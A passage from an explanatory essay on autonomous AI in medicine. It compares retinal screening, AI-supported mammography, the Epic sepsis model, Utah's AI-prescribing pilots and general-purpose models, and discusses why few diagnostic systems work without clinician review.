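Retinopathy cases are plentiful, so a study can expose faults that affect few patients. England screens more than two million people a year for the disease. But a hospital that saw only 20 cases of a disease each year would need 15 years to collect the 300 needed to show a miss rate below 1%.

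IDx-DR gives one of only two results for a usable set of photographs, so there is little room for the hidden value judgements that worry Véliz and colleagues.

A positive result leads to an appointment with an ophthalmologist, not directly to treatment. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes these systems as identifying people who need a specialist, without giving a final diagnosis. The ophthalmologist examines the eye before treating it and can give the patient reasons for the treatment. This weakens the objection that a justified belief about a disease doesn't justify a treatment.

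The last feature is that screening is repeated, so the next examination may catch disease that the system missed. How much this helps depends on how many people return. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* cites research in which only 50–60% of Americans with diabetes on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, had a yearly eye examination. If a system finds 87% of disease at each visit and everyone returns, two rounds would miss 1.7% of cases. If 55% return, they would miss about 7%. Both figures are optimistic because they treat the two results as independent, and a network that misses something in an eye one year may well miss it again the next.

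### Breast screening comes close

Breast screening has nearly all of these features. Radiologists read standard X-ray images (mammograms), and a suspicious image leads to further tests before any treatment. Most women in Sweden are invited for screening every 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The labels are better than those for the retina in one respect, because a biopsy can show whether a suspicious area is cancer. Missed cancers often appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings.

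Breast screening also has a large randomised trial, MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported its final results in January 2026. The trial assigned 105,934 Swedish women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

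| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from an earlier report of the trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises. That report also found that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

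Higher sensitivity with equal specificity meets the definition of superhuman accuracy, although here radiologists and software achieved it together. The interval cancer result is less decisive. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result narrowly meets that target but doesn't establish a reduction.

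The table also shows that AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have grown and become harder to treat, so finding them early was useful, but others might never have harmed anyone. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that early detection was useful for most of them, because they were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. A biopsy can confirm that a growth is cancer but cannot show whether it would have caused harm, so longer follow-up would help to settle this.

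At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial can't show what would happen if software cleared women on its own. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives some idea of the risk. It compared two versions of a commercial model, apparently the product that MASAI used. The older version, whose number matches MASAI's, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. If radiologists had read only the mammograms with top scores, they would not have seen about 13% of those cancers with the older version, or 6.5% with the newer one. A service could send more mammograms to radiologists, but would then save less of their time.

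### Why sepsis is harder

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality, so hospitals want early warnings. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that calculates a sepsis risk score from those records, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

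In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, reports that the model missed 67% of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. That means only about one alert in eight was correct. The AUC was 0.63, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, while Epic's own studies at three sites had found 0.76 to 0.83. Later tests elsewhere gave results similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results from 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUC of 0.65.

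The model was a form of logistic regression, one of the easier kinds to interpret, so opacity in the deep learning sense wasn't to blame. But Epic kept it proprietary. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so part of the model's apparent skill came from the doctors it was supposed to warn. If Epic had published the list of factors, a clinician could have spotted this problem quickly, as doctors did with the asthma rule.

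Epic and the Michigan team also disagreed about what counted as a case. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Graders also disagree about borderline retinas, but they can look at the photograph again, whereas anyone deciding later whether a patient had sepsis must rely on what the staff happened to record.

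Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, so it is harder to interpret than the first, and each hospital retrains it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But at settings that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score needed to reach that sensitivity was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another hospital's threshold could miss many more patients or raise many more false alarms. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 health organisations still used the first.

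Even these better figures are difficult to interpret, because treatment changes the outcome that the model predicts. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organs had deteriorated at around the same time. If 100 patients are heading for sepsis and the model flags 60 of them along with 240 others, its sensitivity is 60% and its positive predictive value is 20%. But if doctors act on the alerts and prevent organ damage in 20 of the 60, those 20 never meet the definition. That leaves 80 recorded cases, 40 of them flagged, and 260 false alarms. The successful alerts therefore reduce the model's measured sensitivity to 50% and its positive predictive value to 13%.

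Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. If an alert leads doctors to order a culture and antibiotics for someone whose organs are failing for another reason, that person may meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert will count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates changed little after the new version arrived, which suggests that either both effects were small or they cancelled out, but we can't tell which from the records. A trial that randomly assigned some wards to receive alerts, and then counted deaths, would avoid the problem.

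Repeated testing also offers less protection. The sepsis model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, but sepsis can kill within days. A person whose retinopathy is missed often has a year or more before it threatens their sight.

### Utah lets software prescribe acne treatment

Prescribing removes another safeguard, because the output is itself the treatment. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which software issues first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review) that doctors oversee the service in three stages.

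ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the software prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors review a sample each week. (Another account, Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, has the second stage covering the first 500 prescriptions, which would make it shorter.)

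The design recreates several features of retinal screening. Patients upload images of their face and answer questions about their medical history, and the software chooses from a short list of approved topical treatments. It can't prescribe pills, and it sends severe or complex cases to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the company to the services in its proposal and bars it from excluding liability for harm in its terms of use. The limit on services resembles London's demand that regulators approve a system for a named task.

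The labels are the weak point. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations. Agreement is a looser standard than a panel's verdict on a photograph, because two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams for the same face, and it doesn't show whether anyone's skin improved. The review thresholds also give limited protection against rare harm. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious mistake would be compatible with a true rate of serious mistakes of up to 3%, and 500 with up to 0.6%.

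Those limits are tolerable for mild acne, where most mistakes cause some irritation and a few wasted weeks, but they would be alarming for chemotherapy. The pilot therefore fits Doshi-Velez and Kim's exemption for decisions whose mistakes have no serious consequences better than it fits their exemption for well-validated systems, which makes it a weak precedent for high-stakes prescribing.

Utah had already gone further with repeat prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. Doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients as they come in and for the next 1,000 afterwards. Renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen is a smaller decision than starting one. But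 1,250 patients is an average of only six or seven per drug, so a fault that affected one rarely used drug could easily go unnoticed in the review.

In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, warns of "scope creep" but notes that most of the drugs are low-risk. The legal position is also unclear. Sara Gerke, who co-wrote *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needed FDA review.

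### General-purpose models

A retinal network does one thing. Models such as ChatGPT accept almost any text or image, and people ask them about symptoms, drugs, scans and insurance forms, sometimes in a single conversation. A tester who wants one accuracy figure for such a model has to calculate

overall error rate = Σ (share of questions of type k × error rate on type k).

A retinal network answers one type of question, but nobody can list all the types a general-purpose model could be asked, and the share of each type depends on what users decide to ask. If a model gets 1% of simple drug questions and 20% of rare-disease questions wrong, its overall error rate is about 2% when rare diseases make up a twentieth of the questions and 10.5% when they make up half. Users can cause this shift just by trusting the model with harder questions.

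Testing can still work if somebody narrows the task. Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff (2025), in *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening*, gave four general-purpose models a public set of retinal photographs. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with an AUC of 0.83, compared with an estimated 0.94 for retina specialists. With its threshold set for high sensitivity, it detected 88% of cases but wrongly flagged 37% of people without the disease. The four models date from 2024 and today's are far more capable, so the scores themselves are out of date.

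Two of the other results are likely to matter for longer. First, these models already did about as well as experts on written medical examinations, including one for ophthalmology trainees, but were much worse than specialists at reading the photographs, so examination marks were a poor guide to performance on the actual task. Second, performance depended on the wording of the prompt. Before Hunt and colleagues adjusted the threshold, GPT-4o's sensitivity varied from 54% to 63% and its specificity from 75% to 91% across three prompts, and the sets of patients it missed overlapped by only about a third. A study of a general-purpose model therefore validates the model only with the prompt tested, and a clinic that rewrites the prompt needs new evidence.

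Hunt and colleagues propose fixing the prompt, the inputs, the form of the answer and the threshold for one clinical task, then validating the whole package, which they call "bundling". State medical boards might license such a bundle to assist doctors, much as they license physician assistants. London's argument could apply to a bundle, which has a named task and a measurable error rate, but it doesn't extend to the same model in open-ended use.

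Hunt and colleagues compare the models to doctors, who are also general-purpose and are licensed without anyone measuring their accuracy task by task. They point to how much diabetic eye disease ophthalmologists missed in earlier studies. This is a good argument for testing doctors more, but a less persuasive one for testing models less. A medical board can assume that a doctor who passes the examination can also see roughly what other doctors see, and that assumption failed for these models.

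Unlike a retinal network, a general-purpose model can also give reasons when asked. But a fluent reason may be no more faithful than a heat map, so it has to pass the same tests as any other post hoc explanation. The trial evidence is still strongest for narrow tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the best evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software marks findings in images, and treats open-ended diagnosis separately.

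### How many diagnostic systems work alone

By December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,430 devices that use AI, 76% of them in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. How many are autonomous depends on the definition. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) examined 104 devices the agency cleared between May 2021 and April 2023. It classed 52% as assistive, meaning a user has to confirm the software's output. Another 27% provided information autonomously, and 21%, or about 22 devices, made a decision autonomously.

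A device can be autonomous in this broad sense without making a diagnosis. In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, the FDA official Heather Agler (2026) applies the term to insulin pumps that adjust their own doses and to a robot that moves a surgical camera to follow the instruments. The pump also shows that a system can do without some of the seven features. It treats the patient directly, but a glucose sensor soon shows whether the dose was right, so a mistake can be corrected before the next appointment.

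Under the stricter definition, a diagnostic result decides what happens next without any clinician reading the image. The established cases are the three systems for diabetic retinopathy: IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), EyeArt and AEYE-DS. Together they make up roughly one in 480 of the AI devices the FDA has authorised.

They cluster around one disease partly because of how the agency works. Of the 104 devices in the 2025 analysis, 103 reached the market by showing they were equivalent to an existing device. The first autonomous system for a new disease has no such equivalent, so its company must take a harder route, as the makers of IDx-DR did. Competitors can then follow more easily.

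### Payment, liability and workflow

Opacity may have little to do with these small numbers. Hunt and colleagues observe that other autonomous systems did not follow quickly, even though retinal screening had cleared the ethical, regulatory and payment hurdles. They blame regulatory complexity, uncertainty and risk, and say a proper validation study often costs tens of millions of dollars. Abràmoff founded the company behind IDx-DR, so he knows these costs first-hand and has a commercial interest in the subject.

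The best evidence for this view is how rarely American clinics use the retinal screening systems they already have. The FDA accepted IDx-DR in 2018 without requiring a reason for each result, and clinics have had a billing code for this screening since 2021. Yet *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* reports that fewer than 5% of people with diabetes had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. Regulators' worries about opacity can't explain such low use. *Retinal Physician* points to ordinary obstacles, such as connecting the software to patient records, training operators and securing lasting payment.

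Outside imaging, payment is a bigger obstacle. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* reports that health systems consistently name the lack of direct payment as a key barrier, and that hospitals cannot bill for many valuable uses, such as sorting patients by risk. A company that expects little revenue is unlikely to spend tens of millions on a trial.

But these obstacles better explain why clinics don't buy proven systems than why most tasks have no proven system to buy. The sepsis model faced low practical barriers because it came from the company that already supplied the hospitals' record software. This helped it spread to hundreds of hospitals but didn't make its accuracy easy to establish, and independent researchers showed only later how many cases it missed.

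Liability belongs partly to both explanations. Hunt and colleagues say that responsibility for an autonomous device's performance generally falls on its creator, while *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the manufacturer's acceptance of liability "innovative but exceptional". A company can take on that risk at a sensible price only if it can estimate how often it will have to pay. A retinal screening company can make that estimate. If it screens a million people, 4% of whom have severe disease, and misses 3% of those, it should expect to miss about 1,200 severe cases. A company selling sepsis prediction would first need agreement on what counts as a miss. Because the same features make accuracy measurable and liability insurable, a task that lacks them can seem to have a purely legal problem.

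Opacity does have some effect of its own. *Integration of AI diagnostic tools into clinical practice for Alzheimer's disease* lists unexplained outputs among the barriers, along with biased data, disrupted workflows and unclear regulation, but doesn't measure which matters most. American law also puts opaque software at a disadvantage. Agler explains that software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a device if it meets four criteria, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Another is that it doesn't process medical images, so no retinal system could qualify, even if clinicians could follow its reasoning. For software that works from patient records, the law in effect accepts an explanation in place of the FDA review that a black box must undergo.

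Legal caution also affects how services use retinal systems. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* attributes the limited use of stand-alone AI to concerns about accountability, liability and regulatory acceptance. It describes a shift towards having an ophthalmologist read every positive result, while the software's negative results are accepted without review. This keeps a person responsible for each referral, but not for the cases the software misses.
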